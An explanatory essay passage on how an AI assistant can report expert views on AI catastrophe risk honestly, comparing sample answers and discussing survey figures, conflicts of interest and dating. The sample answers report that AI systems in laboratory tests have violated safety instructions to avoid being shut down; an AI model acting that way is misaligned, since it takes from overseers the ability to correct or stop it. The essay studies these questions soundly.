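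This is the closest thing to an official consensus on AI risk, and an assistant could easily overstate it. The word "may" commits the members to very little, since someone who puts the risk at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 40% could both honestly sign the sentence. The panel states that its report doesn't represent the views of the United Nations, so "the UN says AI could cause a catastrophe" would be false. The two assessments are also not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

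### Four answers about AI risk

| Wording | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Bare declaration | Yes. Experts agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. |
| Attributed report | Many think it's possible, but they disagree widely about how likely it is. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the middle estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent was 5%. Some said 0% and a few said more than 70%. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. When other researchers were free to name their biggest worry about AI in 2024, about 3% named existential risk. Experts think smaller disasters are much more likely. |
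| Evidence first, then expert opinion | In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It isn't known whether this will lead to a real loss of control. Experts disagree about the chances. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle estimate for human extinction or something similarly permanent was 5%, but answers ranged from 0% to more than 70%. |
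| Evidence alone | In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It isn't known whether this will lead to a real loss of control. |

The bare declaration is the most misleading wording for AI risk. It is defensible if "could" means only that the chance isn't zero, but many users will take it to mean that experts expect a catastrophe. "Experts disagree" is safer, though it may suggest two equal camps, one expecting disaster and one expecting no harm. Most researchers in the 2023 survey belonged to neither camp. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

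Leaving the experts out worked tolerably for vaccines but fails for AI risk, because the user asked what experts think. The evidence-first answer is better and would suit someone who wants to know why people worry. The attributed report best answers the question the user asked. Pearce and colleagues would object to it least, because it gives the date, the group surveyed and the response rate, although the assistant still chose which surveys to mention.

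Supporters of the gateway belief model have little consensus to report on AI risk, because experts don't agree on a number. The 5% is a probability, but a user who is used to climate messages, where the 97% is a share of scientists, may think it means that 5% of researchers expect extinction. The sample answer tries to prevent this by calling the 5% an "estimate of the chance".

If a user asks whether researchers agree on anything, the 2023 survey offers a better consensus message. Of its 1,329 respondents, 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now. The average person considers 62% agreement a consensus, so this result would qualify, but it falls far short of Vickers's threshold. The assistant should just give the percentage. The result also reflects an opinion about priorities and doesn't establish how large the risk is.

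Kahan's advice applies to the word "doomer," which Dietterich and Karanam both use for people who warn of extinction. An assistant that repeated the label would tell some users that it looks down on them, so it would do better to describe the view instead.

The assistant also has to keep its own estimate out of a report about experts. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. The models' median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Newer models' answers were closer together than those of older models.

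This agreement is weak evidence about AI, because the models learned from overlapping text and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, researchers, surveys or similar sources. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among humans. Asking several assistants wouldn't reveal the problem, since most would probably answer near 10%. Kauk asked the models for their own views, so the study doesn't measure how well they report experts' views, but it does show what would happen if an assistant confused the two.

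### When the assistant helps with safety research

People who study AI safety use assistants to search the literature, summarise what the field thinks and draft papers. If an assistant misstates what experts agree on, the mistake can get into their research. Describing expert agreement on AI risk also involves some difficulties that don't arise with vaccines.

The company that made the assistant has a stake in the answer, and O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. The same problem already affects the underlying evidence. *AI explained*, a summary from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, points out that the companies developing the technology produce many of the safety assessments.

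The bias could run either way. A company might want its assistant to play down the risks so that customers and regulators relax. It might also gain from playing them up, because a dangerous product sounds powerful and strict rules can be harder on small competitors. A user therefore can't correct for the conflict of interest by assuming that the truth is a bit worse than the assistant says.

An assistant should certainly disclose when its maker invented the method under discussion, but that may not change much. In the experiment with index funds, people followed a bank's chatbot just as readily when they knew about the bank's interest. It would help more if the assistant led with sources its maker didn't write or pay for, and kept statements by its maker's staff separate from the views of other experts.

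The second difficulty is that the field is small. Suppose 20 people have published on a new method for detecting deception in AI models, and 15 of them think it works, including eight who work for the company that invented it. An assistant could report that 75% of specialists support the method, but among the 12 outside the company the figure is 58%, or seven people. The eight may well be right, since they know the method best, but their agreement adds little evidence. A good answer would give both figures: "Fifteen of the 20 researchers who have published on this think it works. Eight of them work for the company that developed it, and the other 12 researchers are split seven to five."

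The same is true of funding. The 2023 survey had two funders, and another organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey of national security professionals (Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026)). A third of those professionals expected AI to escape human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, according to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*. An assistant should check who paid for such surveys before citing them as independent confirmation of one another. A shared funder is a reason to give more weight to surveys from outside that group of funders, such as the one from University College London. It isn't a sign of fraud, because organisations that worry about a risk are the most likely to pay for research on it.

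The last difficulty is that researchers' opinions change quickly, though more on some questions than on others. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Fourteen months later, the date was 2047. It had moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. An old survey is therefore a poor guide to when researchers expect advanced AI, but it may be a better guide to how dangerous they think it would be.

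Even the second kind of figure needs a date, because both large surveys are now more than two years old. LEAP's panel is more recent, and its experts raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). They also put the risk of a deadly catastrophe this century five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, so their overall estimate should rise whenever new models convince them that progress is rapid. If someone asks an assistant in December 2026 when researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task, it can say that their estimate in October 2023 was 2047, but it shouldn't present that as their current estimate.
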